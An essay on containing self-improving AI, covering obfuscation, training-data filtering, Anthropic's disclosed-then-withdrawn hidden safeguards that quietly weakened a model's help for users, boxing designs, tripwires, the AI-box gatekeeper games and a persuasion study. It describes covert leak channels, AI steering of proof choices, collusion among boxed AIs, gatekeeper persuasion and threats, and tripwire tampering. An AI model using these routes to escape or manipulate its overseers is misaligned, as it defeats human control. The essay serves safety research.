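Cryptographers have long warned against relying on a secret design. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy, and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key, a short secret, should have to stay hidden. One reason for Kerckhoffs's principle is that many people have to know a design, so it tends to leak. Another is that an army can change a key easily, and much faster than it can replace its equipment.

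An AI's design would make a poor key because many people work on it, much of it resembles published work, and a company can't replace it without training a new model. Secrecy can still be useful under the principle, and governments often keep strong ciphers secret too. But makers should ask whether their AI would still be safe if it learned everything about itself, because if it wouldn't be, one leaked document could undo their precautions.

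Developers might instead hope to give an AI its own code in a form that it could run but not understand, which programmers call obfuscation. Under the strictest definition, someone who has the obfuscated code can learn no more from it in a reasonable time than they could by giving the program inputs and reading its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

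The proof relies on programs that can take other programs as input. One such program contains two secret 128-bit numbers, α and β. If it receives α, it outputs β. If it receives the text of a program, it runs that program on α and outputs 1 if the result is β. In every other case it outputs 0.

Someone who holds this program can feed it its own text, and it will output 1. They don't have to understand the text, and scrambling can't prevent this, because a scrambled program must still behave the same way. Someone who can only send inputs has no text to feed in, so they would have to guess the secret numbers, with a chance of about 1 in 2^128 per attempt. To them, the program looks just like one that always outputs 0. So however the program is scrambled, its text reveals something that its outputs don't. The full proof also deals with complications such as programs too small to accept their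 own text.

The theorem shows that no method can fully hide certain contrived programs, but a method might still hide many ordinary ones. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can already do this for very simple programs, such as one that checks a password. The theorem also does not rule out weaker definitions of hiding. Barak and his colleagues proposed one called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs have the same length and behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. This hides which of the two programs the maker started with, but does not guarantee that any particular fact about it stays hidden.

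Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first plausible method for this weaker kind of obfuscation in 2013. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that it is possible under assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. The known methods are still far too slow for anything the size of a large language model.

A company that runs an AI on its own computers mostly doesn't need obfuscation, because the AI never has to hold its own code and the company can keep that code in files the AI can't open. Proposals to run a whole AI in encrypted form use related mathematics, but they are a kind of boxing. Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop an AI from studying its own behaviour, since even under the strictest definition, whoever holds the program can see all its outputs.

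### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

General knowledge of AI is harder to withhold, because a model absorbs it from the text it trains on. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls deliberately limiting an AI's abilities or its access to information "stunting". He argues that an AI stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself cleverer, while one stunted too much is just another piece of unintelligent software.

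Stunting an AI by subject might avoid the dilemma, if its makers could leave out one dangerous field and keep the rest. Developers can make a trained model "unlearn" a field, but a little further training usually brings the knowledge back. Researchers have so begun to filter the subject out of the training text beforehand.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests. The models also substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).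 Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much. But the original training used about 1,800 times as much text, so somebody who can afford to train a model can probably afford to continue the further training beyond 300 million tokens.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a page about something harmless may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to do anything dangerous. They marked the medical tokens with a classifier, then either ignored the model's errors in predicting those tokens during training or replaced the tokens with a blank.

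The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored roughly at chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger ones.

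Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but the model can still learn it later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make that learning harder too. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, but they also periodically adjusted the weights to increase its errors on medical text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also reduced some of the knowledge they wanted to keep, though the trade-off improved in larger models.

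AI research would be harder to remove than medicine. The field consists largely of mathematics, statistics and programming, all of which a good coding model needs. A model that can do calculus and write Python already has much of what it needs to work out how to train a small network. None of these three experiments withheld AI research, and all used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell.

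Filtering is also much less effective once an AI can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use the missing facts when they appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retrieval with further training. An AI with internet access could read about transformers in a few seconds, so filtering would have little effect unless the AI were also boxed.

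Models may also reconstruct what a filter has removed. In an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then say the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had identified it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Rathi and Radford recall a simpler case, in which the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Working out a training method from scattered hints is much harder than naming a city, so filtering might still keep a model from learning a good deal. But makers can't assume a model is ignorant of everything they removed, and would have to test what it knows.

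### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic used the safeguards mentioned earlier, which quietly weakened Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development in an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic. This kind of concealment is easy to confuse with hiding a design. The safeguards covered work such as building the systems for a model's first and largest stage of training, linking many computers to train one model, and designing AI chips. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 might speed up other developers, who could build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

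The safeguards withheld information from customers, whereas hiding a design withholds it from the AI. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it still knew whatever Mythos 5 knew about AI. Anthropic had even given Claude models internal documentation on the safeguards and interviewed them about it. The company disclosed in its system card that the safeguards existed, but a customer would not have known when one was acting.

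Objections began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that an AI that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several other critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would also hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

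According to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*, others worried that if Fable 5 did badly at an AI development task, outsiders could not tell whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard had weakened it. This is a serious drawback because much of the argument about recursive self-improvement depends on how well models can do AI research.

Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement down, but he suggested that for anyone who does, the company with the leading model should agree not to use it for frontier research and let everyone else do so. Howard claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could advance it by using the leading model to build a better one.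 He was right, however, that Anthropic's rule did nothing to slow Anthropic.

The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* partly defends the policy. It accepts that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motives are partly commercial, but treats the silence as the mistake.

Within 48 hours, Anthropic apologised and stopped applying the restriction without telling users. It now sends such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user each time. The restriction remains, though Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred the company to drop it too.

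He also quotes the company's reason for choosing secrecy, which is that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to work against people who know it is there, and that takes longer to build. An invisible one could be narrower, with few false alarms. Anthropic had used secrecy in place of robustness because it was quicker, which Kerckhoffs advised against.

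### What ignorance would cost the makers

An AI that knows nothing about how it was built, including its training and safeguards, can't do much to help its makers inspect it. Anthropic's system card includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the model's alignment. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the documentation on the Fable safeguards, the model raised several concerns, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by the launch.

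The value of this help depends on whether the makers can trust the AI. A misaligned AI that understood the inspection could mislead the inspectors, and in that case keeping it ignorant might be better. But the makers would have to decide whether to keep it ignorant before they knew if it was aligned, since the inspection is meant to find that out. They could have a second, better-informed AI inspect the first, but if the two were similar, the second would learn roughly how it was built itself.

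A model that trains on public text can learn from whatever its makers publish, so hiding its design would also require them to filter their own papers out of its training data or stop publishing them. If they stopped, outside researchers would find it harder to check their work.

Hiding an AI's design from it would probably do the most harm by slowing research. In the video for investors, Brown says that adapting Anthropic's software to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human intervention. A company selling shares has reason to choose a flattering example, but even a much smaller saving of time would be hard to give up. Mythos could hardly have done the work without seeing how Claude runs. Brown also expects Claude to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself. If it does,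 Anthropic could not hide its most valuable training methods from Claude, because Claude would have invented them.

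## The main proposals for boxing an AI

A box restrains an AI no matter what it knows about itself. An AI that invented its own training methods could try them only on the computers in the box and tell people about them only through the channels its makers left open. Designing a box means deciding which channels to leave open and how to close the others.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before any AI was capable enough to need boxing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, such as one that calculates taxes. The program needs the customer's figures, but the customer doesn't want the program's owner to see them. An operating system can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but preventing it from passing on the figures it needs is much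 harder. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

He listed ways the program could leak the figures and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to send, such as its bill, which might encode a few digits of somebody's income. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. The program could, for example, alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, and another program on the same computer could pick up the pattern from changes in its own speed.

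Some storage channels are also hard to spot. Suppose a system won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A program with read-only permission can then leak data by opening and closing the file while a second program repeatedly tries to write to it. Each attempt conveys one bit, depending on whether it succeeds or fails.

Lampson pointed out that a suitable code makes even a noisy covert channel reliable, however small the program's effect on it, provided the effect isn't zero. The channel may be slow, but at one bit a second a program could send about 1,800 words of English in a day, which is plenty for a set of instructions. If an AI's weights filled a terabyte, sending them at that rate would take about 250,000 years. A limit on a channel's capacity can therefore stop an AI from copying itself out and still let it send a message.

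Total isolation, the most secure rule, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even reading a disk involves the operating system. He proposed letting a confined program use other programs only if they were also confined or the customer trusted them. The customer would also determine all input to the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. This could waste a lot of time and computing resources, so a customer might accept a small leak of known size instead. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

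One of his rules applies directly to self-improvement. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, or it could collect data and hand it over later. If an AI's makers wiped it after every question, it could improve itself while working on an answer, but it would start the next question in its original state.

Boxing an AI is harder than Lampson's problem in one respect. The customer in his problem wants the program's results and worries only about what reaches other people. A capable AI's results may themselves be dangerous, because whoever reads them might act on them. Boxing an AI therefore takes more than closing the covert channels, and proposals differ mostly in how they handle the intended ones.

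Boxing an AI can involve restricting its input as well as its output. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) lists information that might help an AI escape, including facts about the researchers, books on psychology or salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware it runs on. People's replies are also input, and an AI can use their response to its first message to improve its second. But restricting input makes alignment harder, because an AI can't learn what people value without information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them. A language model also receives most of this information in training, before anyone boxes it.

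### Boxes that let out almost nothing

The most complete box is the "leakproof" simulated world that Chalmers discussed in 2010. The AI would run in a virtual environment that let in no information about our world and let no information out. Its makers would have to trust the computer running the simulation, and be sure that the simulated world held no clues to the real one.

Such a box would also be useless, because nobody could learn anything from the AI without looking inside, and looking would let information out. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers's own conclusion that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". In a weaker but more practical version, people watch an AI that interacts only with a virtual environment containing few clues about the outside, as DeepMind's Atari-playing program arguably did. Babcock and colleagues consider this a moderate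 precaution. A strong guarantee would require a proof that a full description of the virtual world reveals nothing significant about ours, and they suspect that nobody could produce one.

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The box could let out as little as a single bit of information. As a simplified example of such encryption, you could add a secret number, say 1,000, to 3 and to 4, and give the results to someone who doesn't know the secret. They can add 1,003 and 1,004 to get 2,007, and you can subtract 2,000 to get 7. They have done the sum without seeing the original numbers. Real schemes are far more secure and allow multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to run any program. Craig Gentry published the first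 fully homomorphic scheme in 2009.

In Christiano's box, the AI's code, calculations and output all stay encrypted, and the makers keep the key elsewhere. The computer still gives off heat and radio waves, but if the AI could use these to affect the world detectably, an observer could tell its encrypted run apart from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. Lampson's approach requires finding and blocking every covert channel, whereas encryption makes whatever leaks through those channels meaningless, so the makers don't have to find them all.

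Christiano's most ambitious use for the box was to have an unfriendly AI design a friendly one. After a set time, the makers destroy the AI and run an encrypted test of whether its output is a certifiably friendly AI. They decrypt only the one-bit result. If the new AI passes, they run it, still encrypted, and decrypt its output. With a simpler filter, they could ask the original AI for the answer to any problem that has a single correct solution a program can check.

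The makers have to trust the encryption, the isolation of the key and the filter. Christiano thought the filter was the weak point. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions as an AI rewrote itself, but could not supply missing ones. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI could write it, although people would still need a formal language that could describe friendliness. Nobody has such a language, so Yudkowsky's objection is serious for this use of the box, though it doesn't apply to the narrower uses.

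All of these proposals require much more computation. *FHE can't save us* estimates that encrypted computation takes between 1,000 and 1 million times as much work as ordinary computation, so a job that normally takes a day would take between almost three years and about 2,700 years. A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* thinks even a tenfold increase would be hard to accept, and expects companies to protect against covert channels in ways that need much less computation. Some people are still trying, and *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes one project that began in September 2023. Encryption also keeps the makers from watching the AI work, so they would learn very little besides its answers.

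### Yes, no and proof

Yampolskiy's 2012 protocol is for an AI that runs unencrypted, and it grades communication by how much information passes. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar scheme, in which each higher level restricts input and output more. At the strictest level, the AI answers only a small number of yes-or-no questions, and its makers shuffle the answers before anyone reads them. These restrictions are meant to stop the AI from sending a message complicated enough to persuade or trick a person.

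Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, which the AI might use as a code. Shuffling the answers leaves only the number of yeses, which has 11 possible values. But a reader usually needs to know which answer goes with which question, and anything that restores that link also restores the pattern. Limiting the number of answers probably helps more than shuffling them. Under these limits, the AI can only help people choose among options they have already thought of, and they have to trust both the program that enforces the limits and their own choice of questions.

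A prover can release much more information. It is an AI whose only output is a mathematical proof, which a small program checks line by line and discards if it contains a mistake. People therefore don't have to trust the AI's honesty, but they do have to trust the checker and be sure that the theorem they stated is the one they wanted. A prover would be useful in mathematics and for showing that software meets its specification, but it can't help with anything people can't state formally.

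In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) explained why even a valid proof from an AI may be unsafe. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI chooses which one to give. It could choose one that also encodes a threat, or some other message that tricks people into giving it more influence.

He tried to remove that choice by having the checker report only whether the AI had found a proof of a certain form, always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing carried no message. People would ask for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on until they got a yes. They would then ask for a proof of that length starting with 0, then 1, and so on, and work out the remaining digits the same way. If the AI always found a proof when it could, they would end up with the shortest one, or the first in numerical order if several were equally short, and the AI would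 have no control over which proof they got. A cleverer search could find the length of a trillion-digit proof in only about 80 questions.

Only a yes from the AI is reliable. To get a yes, the AI must show the checker a valid proof, but a no may mean either that it failed to find one or that it withheld one. By choosing when to withhold proofs, it could steer the search towards a proof of its choice. Christiano planned to use a fresh AI for each question and destroy any that failed, which would give each of them a strong reason to answer. Readers objected that the AIs might predict one another's choices and cooperate, with some accepting destruction so that a harmful proof could get through at the end. Christiano at first defended the scheme, then added a note saying that it "doesn't work at all". The ordinary prover is still a reasonable design, but the AI could send a message through its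 choice of proof, and it could convey more information if there were more valid proofs to choose from.

### Oracles and layers

An oracle answers in ordinary language, so it is far more useful than a prover but also releases far more information. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), along with further precautions such as resetting the oracle after each session or comparing several oracles' answers to the same question. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The box prevents it from acting directly, such as by moving a robot or sending an email, but it can still try to persuade the people who read its answers, so its makers have to trust those people.

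*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) also relies on several isolated AIs, which should be as different from one another as possible. It assumes that suitable boxes exist, and acknowledges that using more of them raises the chance that at least one AI escapes. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 10 per cent.

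Most of these designs assume an AI so capable that only a theoretical guarantee would be enough. Babcock and colleagues call this heavy containment, and they doubt that researchers would accept it before being sure they needed it. Their guidelines therefore add two weaker grades, defined by cost. Light containment must be simple and convenient, and uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). Medium containment may cost more, as long as the total stays within the same order of magnitude. It might include special hardware, constant outside supervision, or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

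The guidelines by Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers of different kinds, so that an AI that got through one would face another. They found that people had discovered critical flaws within the previous two years in every major virtual machine and software sandbox they looked at. If each of three layers had a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw the AI could use, and the flaws were independent, the AI would have a one in a thousand chance of getting through all three. Layers of the same type would add much less protection, because a method that defeats one may defeat them all.

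Another proposal is to install tripwires, which shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. A technical tripwire might detect that the AI had modified itself, while a semantic one might detect a plan to deceive its developers. The semantic kind requires a much better understanding of how the AI reasons. Both kinds should be placed where the AI can't read or change them, which is one reason to have barriers inside the box as well as around it. Disconnecting the computers from the internet, for example, wouldn't stop the AI from tampering with its tripwires.

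Babcock and colleagues' earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), warned that communication channels can carry more than people intend. An AI allowed to output only pictures could hide messages in them, or code that exploits a flaw in the software that displays them. The paper suggested that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not have two-way conversations, and that above a higher level people should handle even its log files with great care. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a way for researchers to test an AI that may be unsafe while they work on making it safe, not as a long-term solution.

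### An AI with no reason to leave the room

All the boxes described so far try to prevent an AI from influencing the world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the AI's incentive to do so in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), and developed the idea further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They considered reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A very capable AI of this sort might get more reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward than by doing its task, and it would have to prevent people from interfering to keep that control.

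BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence") is a proposed AI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. A fixed number of steps makes up an episode, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside with the door locked.

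Suppose an episode has ten steps, and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after four so that he can do something for it outside. It gives up as many as six points and gains nothing from what he does, because the episode's rewards are final once he leaves. The operator can leave remembering pages of advice, so this box lets out as much information as an oracle does. But the effects of that advice outside can't change the rewards BoMAI is trying to get, so the usual argument that an AI will seek power whatever its goal doesn't apply. BoMAI would also have no use for a successor outside the room, or for an improvement to itself that it could finish only after the episode.

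Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, which somebody could later alter. BoMAI learns how the world works by comparing hypotheses with its experience. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator typed, and another is that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both fit the evidence equally well. An AI that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would eventually change the stored number.

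To make BoMAI favour the first hypothesis, they penalise memory. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what BoMAI will observe, and its initial probability is multiplied by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory it uses during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ten extra cells starts out about a thousand times less probable if β is one half, and 10²⁰ times less probable if β is one hundredth. Memory used between episodes isn't penalised, so a program can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and catch up with events afterwards. A program in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

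To help BoMAI learn, a second person, the mentor, chooses its actions in some episodes. The probability that the mentor acts in an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, this probability falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but call this speculation.

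The safety theorem concerns what they call benign hypotheses, in which the rewards in an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. It says that as β gets closer to zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on benign hypotheses for good gets closer to 1. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The true description of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
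- Among sufficiently accurate hypotheses, any that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The first makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that engineers can adapt the idea to practical systems.

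The safety argument depends mainly on the second assumption, which the researchers tested only indirectly. They took ten simulated tasks from the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared its width, a rough measure of memory, with the number of variables that described the environment. Environments with more variables generally needed wider networks. A task with 3 variables needed a width of 8, and one with 24 needed 400. But a harder version of the same task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600, so width depends on more than the number of variables. The researchers found no existing data on the question that matters for the safety argument, which is whether modeling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modeling the room alone.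 They present the test as evidence that people can study the assumption, and do not claim to have confirmed it.

The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. It puts no limit on how long BoMAI takes to settle on benign hypotheses, or on what it might do before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, since the mentor could demonstrate it early on. But if the true hypothesis needs a lot of memory, a smaller β makes it less probable at the start, so making BoMAI safer in the long run may also make it slower to learn.

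For the third assumption, they sketched a room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the apparatus, a risk they compare favourably with coal mining. The hardest part is the solid support that holds up the inner box, because it could carry vibrations. They would damp these and mask the rest with noise. They also considered whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos with his body, and decided that he blocks far too few. They believe a nation or a large company could afford to build the room.

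BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the box unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside the box only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. That works if he knows which of his actions would carry out the threat, but he might not know if he had already learned something he meant to use.

### Asking for a battery material

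A company looking for a material that would double the energy a car battery can store could ask an AI that gives only yes-or-no answers. If its chemists have a list of 1,000 candidates, they can find the best one with ten answers, because each answer can halve the list. The method depends on the order of the answers, so the chemists can't let anyone shuffle them. If the best material isn't on the list, these answers can't identify it. The chemists could get a new recipe one bit at a time, but a page of 3,000 characters would take about 15,000 answers, and with that many the AI could send any other page instead.

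With a prover, the chemists would have to state their request as a theorem. They might ask for a compound and a proof that it stores enough energy according to a particular physical model. The checker can confirm the calculation but not that the model is right. It also can't rule out that the compound catches fire or gives off poisonous fumes, unless the chemists included those conditions in the theorem. If a million compounds satisfy the theorem, the AI can choose any of them, which gives it about 20 bits of influence. A hostile AI could use that choice to pick the compound with the worst property that the chemists forgot to exclude.

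In the sealed room, the operator could ask for a complete recipe and an explanation, then use another episode to ask for the best argument against it. This setup is the most useful of the three, but the operator has to give the reward before the door opens, and testing a battery takes a laboratory and several weeks. BoMAI is therefore rewarded for a recipe that convinces him, whether or not it works. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because operators who discover a mistake will be harder to fool next time. If the researchers' assumptions hold, BoMAI also has nothing to gain from making the material dangerous, so a bad recipe would be either a mistake or an attempt to please the operator, and the company could check it for faults as it would a chemist's proposal.

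The company could also ask BoMAI how to train a better AI. BoMAI would have no reason to hide anything in the design, but the new AI would run outside the room, where its rewards could depend on what it did to the world.

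## Why a box may fail to hold a self-improving AI

A box can work as designed and still fail to protect people. The gatekeeper may decide to open it. Even if he keeps it shut, people outside may cause harm by following the AI's advice. The makers can't rely on a general test for harmful programs, because no such test can exist. A system that improves itself may also become able to escape a box that held it at first.

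### Talking the gatekeeper round

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superhuman AI would persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. People often replied that the gatekeeper could just keep refusing, and that they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds. In 2002, Yudkowsky offered to settle the matter by role-play. He played the AI, a doubter played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out.

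The players had agreed on little besides secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and says he had followed the ones for the AI. The person playing the AI may use any argument, honest or not, but can't offer real money or anything else outside the game. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may even break character, as long as he keeps talking.

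Some of these rules make the AI's task harder than it would be in reality, but others make it easier. The gatekeeper has sole authority to open the box and can't consult anybody. The AI's player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say that the AI provides one and that it works. A real company could require several people to agree before opening the box and do its own testing. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers, but left that to others.

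He later played three more games, for stakes in the thousands of dollars, and reported winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who lost has said that he went into the game trying to be indifferent to the money, still supports boxing, and doubts Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Another enthusiast who played the AI reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

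Nobody outside the games can tell how the AI player won, because the rules forbid either player to reveal what happened unless both consent. Yudkowsky defends this secrecy on the grounds that readers of a transcript would say the winning argument would never have worked on them, and so learn nothing. He is probably right, but the secrecy also hides whether a real AI could use the winning argument. A player might, for instance, persuade the gatekeeper that losing the game would make the public take AI more seriously. Yudkowsky has said there was no special trick, but outsiders cannot check this. The players were also volunteers, mostly from a small community that already knew his views.

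Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but other writers have relied on them more heavily. Babcock and colleagues write that the experiment "found" that human factors make containment difficult, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, write that it "shows" that people can't rely on an AI that only answers questions to stay harmless. Nobody can tell from five games how often gatekeepers give in. The games do count against the claim that a person who has resolved to refuse will always refuse, since a single exception refutes it.

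The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* questions the results for another reason. Prison guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and the essay doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. This is a good objection to the game, but it only partly applies to AI. A guard has no right to free anyone and expects punishment if he does, whereas Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper open the box. A guard also wants nothing from the prisoner, while an AI's makers built it to get something from it and might get more by letting it out. The comparison suggests that the gatekeeper, like a guard, should have no authority to release the AI.

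### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Much better evidence about persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

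| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were was higher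 than the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims. This is worrying for a gatekeeper who expects to notice when an AI is lying.

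But Hackenburg and colleagues trained the persuaders and gave the participants no training, warning or instruction to resist. Participants could change their opinion about a policy without losing anything, and the donors gave away at most a pound that they had just received. Even so, only 48 per cent of the participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. A trained gatekeeper would know that he was talking to an AI and what it might want, and he would be refusing to do one particular thing. The experiments show that current AI is more persuasive than experts in this setting, but they can't show how often it would persuade such a gatekeeper. A more capable AI might also do better than the ones they tested.

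The same experiments suggest some defences. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A box could easily impose the same limits. But the slowed AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted one, so most of the persuasion would remain. The gatekeeper would face a tireless opponent about as persuasive as a champion debater.

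A company might do better to require anyone who wants to open the box to spend some time away from the AI before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers took no measurements in between, so they can't say how long a delay would be enough. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect.

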